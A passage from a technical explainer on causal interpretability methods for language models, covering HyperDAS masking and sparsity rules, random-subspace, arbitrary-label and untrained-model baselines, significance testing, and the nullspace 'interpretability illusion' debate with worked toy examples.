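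- The attribute may come before the name, as in "The official language of Vienna is". Hiding everything from "official" onwards also hides Vienna, which leaves the search nothing to swap. Hiding only "official language" doesn't help, because the activations at "Vienna" already depend on those words.
- The source prompt may reveal the question. *Bucketing the Good Apples* uses the same template for both prompts, and "People in Paris speak" as a source would tell the search what the base prompt asks. The mask then has to cover both prompts.
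- Some models, such as BERT, read in both directions, so every activation can reflect the whole prompt. There the researcher would have to run the model on a shortened prompt and give the search only those activations.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the shortcut with an example of the tokens that an unmasked search selects, but they published no comparison of HyperDAS's scores with and without the mask. We therefore don't know how much an unmasked search relies on the shortcut, or how much higher it would score.

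Their other ablations, in which they removed one part of HyperDAS at a time and tested it on cities, give some indirect evidence:

| Version | Cause | Isolate | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| full HyperDAS | 70.8 | 93.9 | 82.4 |
| encoding depends only on the description | 68.2 | 83.9 | 76.1 |
| swaps whole activations instead of a subspace | 0.8 | 97.4 | 49.1 |
| lookup table replaces the encoding network | 15.1 | 46.9 | 31.0 |

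The version without a subspace is the most informative. If the shortcut had been available, this version should have done very well, like the gated whole-activation swap in the made-up example, but it almost never changed the target attribute. The formula predicts this result for a search that can't detect which attribute the prompt asks about and can make only a crude swap. Making no change also worked better during training, because isolate examples made up 59 percent of the city data. So the mask probably blocked the shortcut on cities, provided that this run used it as the main runs did. The training run might also have failed for an unrelated reason. Running the same experiment without a mask would have ruled that out.

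The second row is harder to interpret. In that version, the encoding network has no access to the model's activations, although the step that pairs tokens still does. The cause score fell by less than 3 points, but the isolate score fell by 10. Access to the prompts may have helped HyperDAS choose a better subspace for each pair of cities. It may also have helped it guess the question from the visible words, which would mainly raise the isolate score. Even without this access, HyperDAS scored 9 points above MDAS on cities, so most of its advantage there does not depend on the access.

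The lookup table's poor result is harder to interpret. An encoding that depends only on the description gives each description a fixed vector, which a table could also store. If each attribute had one fixed description, the gap between 76.1 and 31.0 must come from how easily the two versions train.

### Forcing one-to-one token pairs

Weighted swaps create a second way for a search to score well without locating anything. The search can spread the source's content over many tokens or blend many activations into one. To counter this, Sun and colleagues add a penalty during training and apply a stricter rule at test time.

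Suppose that training has produced these weights for part of the Vienna prompt:

| Base token | "I" | "love" | "Paris" | leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vie" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "nna" | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| "is" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The penalty, called the sparsity loss, adds up the weights that each source token $c$ has across all base tokens, and counts the total only if it is above 1:

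$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \begin{cases} s_c & \text{if } s_c > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\text{with}\quad s_c = \sum_b g_{b,c}$$

$C$ is the number of source tokens. In the example, "Paris" has a total of 1.65 and the other two are well below 1, so the loss is $1.65/3 = 0.55$. Training minimises the prediction loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{sparse}}$. The weight $\lambda$ is 0 for the first half of training and then rises steadily to 1.5, so HyperDAS first finds a solution that works and then has to simplify it.

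At test time, HyperDAS keeps a pair only if its weight is the largest in both its row and its column. It rounds that weight up to 1 and all others down to 0. In the table, it keeps only the pair "nna" and "Paris". "Paris" is also the largest entry in the row for "is", but "nna" has a larger weight in the "Paris" column. HyperDAS can keep several pairs in one prompt as long as no token appears twice.

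An experiment on occupations shows why the one-to-one rule is necessary at test time. Three versions of HyperDAS, trained with no sparsity loss, a moderate amount and too much, all had disentangle scores of about 94 with fractional weights, so those scores alone could not distinguish them. Without the loss, HyperDAS copied the last token of the source's entity into most of the base prompt. With too much, it filled the base tokens with a blend of all the source activations. Both solutions did worse under the one-to-one rule, and the blend failed completely.

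A penalty for sparsity can produce a blend because the formula only limits each source token's total. If ten base tokens each take a tenth of their content from each of ten source tokens, every total is exactly 1 and the loss is zero. The penalty therefore rules out copying one token everywhere but not blending, which the test-time rule prevents.

### Reading from one token and writing to another

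If a token's activation stores the city's country, a search should read the country from that token in the source prompt and write it to the corresponding token in the base prompt. HyperDAS often reads and writes at tokens that don't correspond. For three-token city names, it read from the last token of the name in at least 95 percent of source prompts, but it wrote to the second-last token of the base name.

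HyperDAS can control the output without writing to the token where the model stores the country. Later positions attend to all the tokens of the name, so a value written to the second-last token can still affect the answer. But if HyperDAS changes only that token, whatever the last token stores about Austria is still there. The model then answers "France" because the inserted value outweighs the original without replacing it. The model might also spread the country over several tokens, which would make writing to the second-last one less strange.

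The symmetric version of HyperDAS is meant to prevent such mismatches. To compute a pair's weight, HyperDAS concatenates the base and source activations and feeds them through a linear map. The symmetric version randomly swaps their order, so the map can't treat the two prompts differently. With this change, HyperDAS chose the last token of the name in both prompts.

The average score fell from 84.7 to 76.9 with the symmetric version. Almost all of the drop comes from verbs, whose cause score fell from 93.0 to 42.3. On cities and physical objects, the symmetric version did slightly better than the original. For cities at least, HyperDAS gained nothing by writing to the second-last token, and I see little reason to prefer the asymmetric version there.

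The symmetric version failed when one network had to cover all five entity types. This is the search mentioned earlier that scored 54.8 and hardly ever changed the target attribute. The paper reports 80.7 for the asymmetric version, although its ten cause and isolate scores average 81.7. Since symmetry worked for most entity types with separate networks, the symmetric version's low score may well be a training failure rather than evidence that the model reads and writes attributes in different places.

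The tokens HyperDAS chose in the base prompt also varied with depth, although it read from the entity's name in the source prompt at every layer examined. In layer 7, its choices in the base prompt were erratic and included the marker that begins every prompt. In layer 15, it wrote to the entity's name. In layer 29, it often picked punctuation, such as braces, in prompts written as structured data. Sun and colleagues note that nobody had known such tokens to store attributes.

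Some of these choices can't be places where the model stores the city's attributes. The opening marker comes before everything else, so its activation is the same for every prompt. An opening brace before the name can't contain information about the city either, because the model hasn't processed the name yet. A swap at such a token inserts a value where the model had none. However, attention could have moved the country to punctuation after the name by layer 29.

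For tokens after the name, it helps to compare the effect of a learned direction with that of swapping the whole activation at the same place, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) did in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Swapping the whole activation involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on from there. They measured each effect as a share of the change caused by replacing the entire prompt. In a small Qwen model given a film review, swapping the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produced 9 percent of that change, while a single direction learned by DAS produced 86 percent.

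Across six small models, swapping the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, swapping the learned direction moved the output even though swapping the whole activation, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, did not significantly move it the expected way. The median effect at these 4,300 locations was only 4 percent of the full change, but a tenth of the effects exceeded 43 percent.

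Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test HyperDAS, but it uses the same kind of training loss and also chooses where to apply it. It can therefore select tokens where a well-aimed change has a large effect, even if the model doesn't keep the attribute there. Before concluding that Llama stores countries in punctuation, a researcher should swap the whole activation of the punctuation token between two prompts that differ only in the city. If the country in the answer doesn't change, the search explains the finding better than the way the model stores countries does.

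### What later methods let the search see

*HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), by some of the HyperDAS team, trains a similar network to generate steering vectors, which push a model towards a requested behaviour such as answering in programming syntax. The network adds its vector at every token position, so it doesn't have to choose tokens and needs neither the sparsity loss nor one-to-one pairs. *HYPERSTEER* also hides nothing from the network, which scored higher when it had more information. On requests absent from training, a version that read only the request scored 0.37 out of 2 on Gemma 2 2B. Adding the text of the prompt raised the score to 0.48, and adding the model's activations raised it to 0.61.

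This is useful for steering but calls for caution when locating a concept, because a network given more information can control the model better without finding anything new inside it. A comparison between two searches is fair only if both have access to the same information, or if the extra information can improve the score only by leading to a better subspace.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* goes back to fixed token positions. Its contribution concerns where the labels come from, and it describes automatic token choice as independent of that. Fixed positions give up the main advantage of HyperDAS but also remove the need for a mask. On RAVEL, the method did worse than DAS with every model and attribute tested. Its labels there come from the model's own probabilities, which are spread thinly over many possible answers.

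Even where a mask is needed, it only stops the search from conditioning its choices on the question. The search can still find a bad subspace that works for every question by controlling the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Sutter and colleagues found such subspaces even with linear maps.

### Checking a search for leaks

The same reasoning applies to any search that makes a separate choice for each example. In RAVEL, the correct output of a swap depends on three facts: whether the prompt asks about the target attribute, the base entity's value, and the source entity's value. The search needs the target attribute and the entity's position as inputs. Any information it gets about the three facts could serve as a shortcut.

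The easiest check is to train a classifier on everything the search takes as input and have it predict which attribute the prompt is about. The classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common attribute. If it can predict the attribute from the words "People in", the mask needs to start earlier or the templates need rewriting. This check doesn't require retraining the search, and it would have revealed the original shortcut immediately.

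A second check reuses the search's choices on a different question. We let HyperDAS choose the tokens and the subspace for latitude on a prompt that asks for Vienna's latitude. Then we freeze both and use them for a swap on a prompt that asks for Vienna's country. If the subspace is a genuine latitude subspace, the model still answers "Austria". If the search relied on recognising the question, the model will probably answer "France" instead.

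Repeating the ablation without a subspace is also worthwhile for every new search, with the same mask as in the main experiment. If swapping whole activations scores well above doing nothing, the separation comes from the search's choice of when and where to swap. This check is less reliable when the prompt pairs share many values, because a whole swap then preserves some attributes by chance.

The mask leaves one of the three facts almost fully exposed. HyperDAS reads the activations at "Paris" in every layer, including those from which it could infer "France", and it can adapt the subspace to that answer. A search could then learn to write the expected answer into the base prompt instead of transferring a variable. One remedy is to make the subspace depend only on the description, as in the ablation that scored 76.1 on cities. That version scores 6 points lower, but it applies the same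 128 directions to every pair of cities, so a researcher can save them and test them on cities held out from the search.

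## Baselines for a search that could succeed with nothing to find

Suppose a search has produced one fixed set of 128 country directions, and swapping the components along them between unseen cities gives the predicted country 75 percent of the time. The directions may encode the country, or the search may be so flexible that it would have scored about as well with no country subspace to find. The most direct way to find out is to repeat the procedure in such a case, which researchers create by replacing the directions, the labels or the model.

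### Random subspaces of the same size

The cheapest baseline swaps a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, which shows how often the predicted answer appears after any swap of that size. If $\delta$ is the difference between the source and base activations, a random subspace with $k$ of the $d$ dimensions contains on average a share $k/d$ of its squared length:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|R^\top R\,\delta\|^2 = \frac{k}{d}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

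The baseline matters more as the subspace grows. A subspace of 128 dimensions makes up 3 percent of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, and a share that small will rarely change an answer. In Dalton's search for the carry, the subspace fills half the residual stream.

The baseline can be high even for a single direction. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used texts that give an object two colours, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting, to look for a subspace that controls which context the model answers from. In one run on Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a single direction learned by DAS produced the intended colour in 88 percent of held-out cases. Swapping a random direction produced it in 58 percent, as did swapping the difference of class means. Steele and colleagues attribute the 58 percent rate to leakage, because their swap carries over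 some of the source's colour whichever direction they use. Running the same prompts with no swap would show how often the model names the intended colour anyway.

One random direction is not enough for a baseline, because a weak draw can make an ordinary result look like a discovery. When Steele and colleagues added directions to the activation instead of swapping them, three random directions at the same layer changed the answer in 2 to 57 percent of cases. With 20 draws, the range was 16 to 58 percent, and the difference of class means fell inside it at 48 percent.

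Random subspaces are also a weak baseline for DAS because they are untrained. Outperforming them shows that training helped, but training would also help if it exploited something unrelated to the concept, so a stricter baseline has to include training.

### Arbitrary labels

*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of causal interpretability methods on linguistic tasks, includes such a baseline. It keeps the prompts and their division into two classes but replaces the correct next words with "dog" and "give". In a task on grammatical gender, where the labels might be "he" and "she", the search has to find a subspace that makes the model output "dog" or "give" when swapped. No model has learned that rule, so any success comes from the search itself.

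The benchmark measures a swap's effect by an odds ratio, the factor by which the swap multiplies the odds of the source's label over the base's label. If the odds were 1 to 9 before the swap and 9 to 1 after it, the ratio is 81. The benchmark then subtracts the result on the arbitrary labels from the result on the real ones, as in selectivity for probes. DAS needs this correction more than the other methods tested because it is the only one that trains on the model's output. *CausalGym* also cites a 2023 finding that a variant of DAS had a substantial effect with irrelevant labels, and even on a model with random weights.

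This control tests for only some of the possible failures, because the classes are still real and only the link from class to output is invented. The search can still use whatever information the model has about gender. For countries, the equivalent would be to label every Austrian city "Japan" and every French city "Brazil". Giving each city its own random country would only check for memorisation, which testing on new cities already does.

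"Dog" is a very unlikely continuation of most sentences, so a search may fail to make the model output it, even if the same search could easily have found a spurious link to a more plausible word. Swapping one country name for another seems a fairer test, because the model is already likely to answer with a country.

### Untrained models and models that fail the task

A network with random weights has learned nothing about countries or grammar. If the search still scores well on it, the score must come from the search and from how the network's architecture transforms its input.

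*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports this test for alignment maps of different flexibility. The simplest left the neurons as they were, and the next was a rotation, as in ordinary DAS. The most flexible were reversible neural networks, which bend the activation space. They have to be reversible because a swap requires converting the altered coordinates back into an activation that the model can process.

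One test case was the small network from the original DAS experiment, which decides whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Guessing gives an IIA of about 50 percent. With the most flexible map, the search for both equalities reached over 80 percent in the first layer of an *untrained* network in the best of five runs. On the trained network, the finding that the equalities are easier to locate in the first layer than in later ones disappeared with flexible maps. The score with rotations still fell substantially by the third layer, but the reversible networks scored almost perfectly in all three.

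The other test case was indirect object identification. A model should complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The hypothesis is that the model stores whether the names follow the pattern ABBA, as here, or ABAB, and uses this to choose a name. If so, swapping the stored pattern should make it choose the other name. With reversible networks as maps, the IIA was 100 percent on untrained Pythia models of all four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The score only compares the two names, so an untrained model could score 100 percent even if it gave other words a higher probability than either name.

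The two smallest Pythia models are another useful baseline because, unlike untrained models, they have learned to process text but still can't do the task. The search aligned the algorithm with these models too, though less accurately than with their untrained versions. This may be because small models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the relevant information harder to extract with the map.

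A high score on a model that fails the task is harder to interpret than one on an untrained model, because the failing model might compute the intermediate variable correctly and make its error afterwards, as Alpaca seemed to do with prices. Researchers usually discard prompts that the model gets wrong, but doing so here would remove most of the examples that make this baseline informative.

### Why an unrestricted map can always succeed

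The same paper proves that these results are not accidents of one task. If the alignment map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even an endless one, as all finite texts do.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer retains all the information about the input.
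3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation exists that would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* includes a proof that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second condition, if one ignores rounding. In the small trained network, no two of the 1.28 million inputs checked had the same activations.

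The proof builds the map layer by layer, but two prompts are enough to show the idea. Suppose the map sends the activation for Vienna to the coordinates $(1, 1)$ and the activation for Paris to $(2, 2)$. We declare the first coordinate to be the country variable. Its value identifies the prompt, and therefore the country. Replacing Vienna's first coordinate with Paris's gives $(2, 1)$, which neither prompt produces. The map is still undefined there, so we can match $(2, 1)$ to any unused activation that makes the network output "France". Likewise, we match $(1, 2)$ to an unused activation that makes it output "Austria".

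The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. There are infinitely many of them, because small changes to an activation have only small effects on the output. Each combination can therefore have its own activation, which keeps the map invertible.

For 200 cities there are 39,800 mixed combinations, one for each ordered pair of different cities. The map is then a lookup table whose 39,800 answers were all supplied by whoever built it. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to give each answer. A rotation can't assign a separate outcome to each pair, because it computes every altered activation from the same few directions.

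The theorem doesn't cover the untrained networks, which violate the fifth condition, but the construction suggests why the search worked on them. A swap between two different prompts normally creates a mixed combination, even if both prompts have the same value for the variable. The map can therefore influence the answer in nearly every example that counts towards the IIA, and the network's own wrong answers appear only without a swap.

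### Ruling out a lookup table

Experiments give some support to allowing only rotations, which are linear, because the rotation's score distinguished models that could do the name task from models that couldn't. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, and the rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. A reversible network with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout, even before the model was trained.

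However, the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too. Restricting the map also assumes that the concept is linear, which is often something the researcher wants to find out. If the model stores a variable along a curve, a restricted map will miss it. The restriction doesn't rule out false findings either, since *Parasite Features* reports a different kind with linear maps.

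The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* stresses that the proof uses complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, which amounts to extreme overfitting, and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data. When the paper tested the hypothesis that the small network stores the identity of the first object, accuracy on new inputs stayed near 50 percent, even with a reversible network as the map. With only 1,000 training examples, the map reached over 99 percent on those same examples. With 1.28 million, it could not get above 55 percent even on the training data, probably because it lacked the capacity to memorize that many examples.

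Testing on new inputs should expose a lookup table. The original name experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names. When the team used separate sets of names, the search failed completely on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the reversible network still reached 100 percent and the rotation did reasonably well. This is the strongest evidence that the trained model contributes something the untrained one does not.

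The same safeguard didn't work for the equality task, whose objects are freshly drawn random vectors. The 80 percent score on the untrained network was already measured on objects absent from training. A map with enough capacity can apparently learn to compare objects itself, using a network that has scrambled the input without losing information. Success on new inputs shows that the map and the network together follow the rule, but we can attribute the rule to the network only if the same map fails when paired with an untrained network.

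Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, place more weight on new inputs. They connect the theorem to an old philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that simple definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to run a program. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a neural network does implement an algorithm if a map gives full control over the output. But they argue that such a claim can be true without explaining anything. A good explanation should let us predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs or after further training, and a contrived map gives no reason to expect that it will.

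In 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues, variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. For example, a price comparison might switch from dollars to Turkish lira. This test is more demanding than an ordinary held-out set because the researcher has to use the subspace to predict behaviour that played no part in the search. It doesn't help a researcher who only wants to know how the model handles the original prompts.

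**Accuracy against complexity.** A third option is to try maps of increasing complexity and report the accuracy of each. On the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map scored well at every stage of training, but the maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training progressed. The complexity of the simplest map that works is therefore informative even when the best score is always 100 percent.

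Nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies, and researchers working on probes never settled the question either. I think a researcher can avoid much of the difficulty by running each map on both the trained and the untrained model. If the trained model does much better with a simple map, and the two models' results converge as the maps become more complex, the gap with the simple map is evidence about the trained model.

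### Several algorithms for one network

A result that beats all these baselines may still support more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues call an interpretability task identifiable if only one of the explanations under consideration fits best. IIA scores each hypothesis separately, so incompatible hypotheses can score equally well. They cite exhaustive searches on toy networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

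Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the equality task. Imagine a network that stores whether the left pair is equal and, separately, the final answer, which it computes directly from all four objects. It never stores whether the right pair is equal. But the right pair is equal exactly when the left equality and the final answer agree, so these two stored values determine the missing one:

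| Left pair equal? | Final answer | Implied right pair |
|---|---|---|
| yes | true | equal |
| yes | false | unequal |
| no | true | unequal |
| no | false | equal |

A map can therefore present "right pair equal" as a variable even though the network never compares the right pair as a separate step. To change this variable from equal to unequal while the left pair stays equal, the map changes the stored answer from true to false. The hypothesis of two separate equalities predicts the same change, so every such swap would succeed. If the network stores the left equality and the answer along two separate directions, a rotation can't produce the extra variable, because checking whether the two values agree isn't a linear operation.

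Méloux and colleagues distinguish two reasons why several explanations fit. Sometimes the data are too weak to distinguish them, and restricting which explanations are admissible helps. In other cases, several routes in the network can each produce the behaviour, and researchers need more specific interventions to separate them. Removing difficult test cases cannot rule out any of the explanations, because every explanation that fitted all the cases also fits the smaller set. If several explanations remain tied, researchers should report all of them.

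### The dead salmon and its statistical test

The untrained-network baseline runs the whole analysis on a system that certainly lacks the mechanism, to see whether the analysis reports one anyway. Méloux and colleagues model this baseline on a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Standard software reported that regions of the salmon's brain responded to the emotions. The researchers had deliberately skipped the correction for testing thousands of locations at once, without which some locations will pass the threshold by chance.

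To turn this into a statistical test, they repeat the analysis on $B$ such systems, the null models, and count how many score at least as well as the real model:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null scores} \ge \text{real score}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21 = 0.048$, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The full search has to be repeated on each null model. If a researcher picked the best of 192 sites in the real model, it should be compared with the best of the 192 sites in each null model, so that the comparison accounts for the luck involved in picking the best site.

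Méloux and colleagues applied the test to linear probes rather than swaps. They trained probes to recognise positive and negative film reviews from BERT's activations, and compared them with probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers may well contain grammatical information, but much of it is available from the words themselves, so finding it there is little evidence of what BERT has learned.

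Randomising all the weights is one of several possible null models. Resetting a single block tests whether that block matters, and shuffling the labels tests whether the search can fit noise. A checkpoint from early in training shows what the model had before it learned the task. Several of these baselines don't require retraining the model, but DAS has to be rerun each time. Repeating a full sweep twenty times would take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to choose a few sites first.

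The test is meant only to remove dead-salmon results, which Méloux and colleagues call a low bar. A small $p$ value means a random system rarely does as well, but it doesn't measure how large the advantage is. Papers usually report IIA as a single number without a range.

### From a raw score to a margin

Steele and colleagues published enough detail to calculate one. Across three runs with 200 held-out examples each, their single learned direction changed the answer in 96 percent of cases on average, with a range of 88 to 100. Random directions averaged 56 percent, with a range of 53 to 58. The margin is

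$$0.96 - 0.56 = 0.40.$$

If the only uncertainty came from the choice of test examples, we could treat each average as a proportion of 600 independent cases. The standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \cdot 0.04}{600} + \frac{0.56 \cdot 0.44}{600}} = 0.022,$$

and the 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, would run from 0.36 to 0.44.

That interval is too narrow, because the runs differ by more than the choice of examples can explain. The published averages and ranges imply scores of about 0.88, 1.00 and 1.00 for the learned directions, and 0.53, 0.57 and 0.58 for the random ones. Their standard deviations are 0.069 and 0.026. Treating each run as one observation gives

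$$\sqrt{\frac{0.069^2}{3} + \frac{0.026^2}{3}} = 0.043.$$

With only three runs per condition, a cautious 95 percent interval for the margin extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, from 0.22 to 0.58. A perfect score would give a margin of only 0.44, so the plausible range is about 0.22 to 0.44. The learned direction clearly beats a random one, but its advantage could be little more than half the difference between the averages. Three random directions can't produce a $p$ value below $1/4$, so a formal test would need more draws.

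The same calculation works with any other baseline in place of 0.56, and the highest available baseline gives the most informative margin. If a learned direction scores 0.96 on the real labels and 0.90 on arbitrary ones, its margin is only 0.06, however badly random directions score.

Margins from different experiments are easier to compare as a share of the room above the baseline:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

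Here this is $0.40/0.44$, or 91 percent. Steele and colleagues use the same scale to test whether a subspace trained on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, also controls others, such as a belief or a memory. Their ceiling is the score on the kind of context used for training, and they set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. Pythia passed with 0.89. Qwen and Falcon3 averaged 0.73 and 0.71, but their lowest runs scored 0.67 and 0.66, so whether those two models pass depends on the random seed.

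## Swaps that work by activating directions the model leaves unused

A learned direction can control the output much better than random directions do and still work through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described one way this can happen and called it an interpretability illusion. The researchers who developed DAS replied that it is not an illusion. Both sides base their arguments on a network small enough to check by hand.

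### A network with three hidden units

The network takes one number $x$, multiplies it by the input weights $(1,0,1)$ to get three hidden units, and combines these with the output weights $(0,2,1)$:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$$

The network copies its input to its output. The first hidden unit varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero, though any other value would change the output. The third carries the input to the output.

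Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so the activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. Swapping the third unit gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Now take the direction $r = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which doesn't involve the third unit. The two activations differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along it, so the swap adds $(4/\sqrt2)\,r = (2,2,0)$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (3,2,1), \qquad y = 0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$$

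The output is again 5, although the third unit still holds the base value. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and puts half of it into the dormant unit, where the output weight of 2 restores the full difference. This happens for any pair of inputs.

Swapping either unit alone would have no effect, because the disconnected unit doesn't influence anything later in the model and the dormant unit is zero on both inputs. If the direction lies at an angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected unit, swapping along it changes the dormant unit by $\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$ times the difference in the disconnected unit. This change is largest at 45 degrees, so a search that favors larger effects should weight the two units about equally.

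### The nullspace test

Feed-forward blocks have plenty of disconnected directions. Each block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units, which a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions must therefore map to zero. They form the nullspace of $W_{\text{out}}$, and the directions perpendicular to all of them form its row space. Any direction splits into a part in each, $r = r_{\text{null}} + r_{\text{row}}$. If $\delta$ is the source activation minus the base activation, a swap along $r$ changes the block's output by

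$$(r_{\text{null}}\cdot\delta + r_{\text{row}}\cdot\delta)\; W_{\text{out}}\, r_{\text{row}}$$

The row-space part alone determines the direction of the change in output, but both parts determine its size. In the illusion, nearly all of that size comes from $r_{\text{null}}\cdot\delta$, a difference between the prompts that $W_{\text{out}}$ would normally discard.

Makelov and colleagues therefore repeat the swap along the row-space part alone. If the effect survives, this is evidence against the illusion; if it mostly disappears, the original swap depended on the nullspace. They also check whether activations for the two kinds of prompt differ mainly along the row-space part or the nullspace part.

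### The result in GPT-2 Small

They tried this on indirect object identification, the name task from the previous section, with prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small arrives at the answer, "Mary". At the last token, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

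A source prompt with Mary and John in the opposite order should reverse the signal and make the model answer "John". Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for this among the hidden units of the layer-8 feed-forward block, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates. Their measure was the fractional logit difference decrease:

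$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the swap}}{\text{logit difference before the swap}}$$

The logit difference is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. An FLDD of 0 means no change, and at 100 percent the model has no preference between the names. The table gives the average FLDD, with the share of changed answers in brackets, both in percent:

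| What the swap replaces | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| whole activation | −8 (0.0) | 123.6 (54.8) |
| learned direction | 46.7 (4.2) | 140.7 (74.8) |
| its row-space part | 13.5 (0.2) | 127.5 (63.1) |
| its nullspace part | 0 (0.0) | 13.9 (0.4) |

In the feed-forward block, the learned direction loses most of its effect without its nullspace part, and replacing the whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the predicted equal mixture. The order of the names is much clearer along the nullspace part than along the row-space part.

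The evidence supports the residual-stream direction. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the learned direction lies in the subspace covered by the query matrices of three heads known to read the signal. This subspace has 192 of the 768 dimensions and contains 91 percent of the learned direction's length, compared with about half for a random direction. The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified were also the only components whose output along the learned direction depended on the order of the names.

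The feed-forward result could also mean that the block contains two subspaces that both carry the order of the names and cancel each other out, in which case swapping one of them reveals something real. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, because the same kind of direction should exist in any feed-forward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. To test this, they sent the activations through a block with random weights and added only the change caused by the swap to the real block's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. I find this the strongest evidence in the paper, since a block with random weights can't have learned to store the order of names.

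The problem also persists with larger subspaces. A 100-dimensional subspace in the same block reached an FLDD of 62 percent. Splitting each of its directions into two parts and swapping along all 200 reduced this to 17 percent, because differences in the nullspace could no longer change the activation along other directions.

In a second experiment, DAS learned directions in GPT-2 XL's feed-forward blocks that changed the facts the model stated. For the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, for example, the learned direction made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared without the nullspace part. This may explain the earlier finding that a small change to $W_{\text{out}}$ can make a model state a false fact even when the edited layer doesn't seem to store the true one. Makelov and colleagues approximated such edits by changing activations along one direction. Without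 that direction's nullspace part, the change achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the false answer's probability.

### The reply from the researchers behind DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object first to the idea that a genuine direction should avoid the nullspace. Inputs to the toy network produce activations only along the line through $(1,0,1)$, and nothing makes that line perpendicular to the nullspace of the output weights. In larger networks, too, natural variation will usually lie partly in the nullspace, so they see the phenomenon as a fact about geometry. They would regard a convincing case in a real model as "evidence of latent causal structure".

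They then apply the test to the direction $(0,0,1)$, the third hidden unit, which everyone agrees carries the input. The row space is the line through $(0,2,1)$. Projecting $(0,0,1)$ onto it gives $r_{\text{row}} = (0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and the remainder, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, lies in the nullspace. With inputs 1 and 5, $r_{\text{row}}\cdot\delta = 0.2\cdot 4 = 0.8$, so the swap gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = (1,0,1) + 0.8\,(0,0.4,0.2) = (1,\ 0.32,\ 1.16), \qquad y = 0.64 + 1.16 = 1.8$$

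The output rises by 0.8 instead of 4, only 20 percent of the effect, so the test appears to reject the one obvious direction.

The arithmetic is correct, but the swap formula requires a direction of length one. The row-space part has a squared length of $0.4^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.2$, and using it as it stands makes the swap move the activation only 20 percent as far as it should. Rescaled to unit length, it becomes $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, which gives

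$$h_{\text{new}} = (1,\ 1.6,\ 1.8), \qquad y = 3.2 + 1.8 = 5$$

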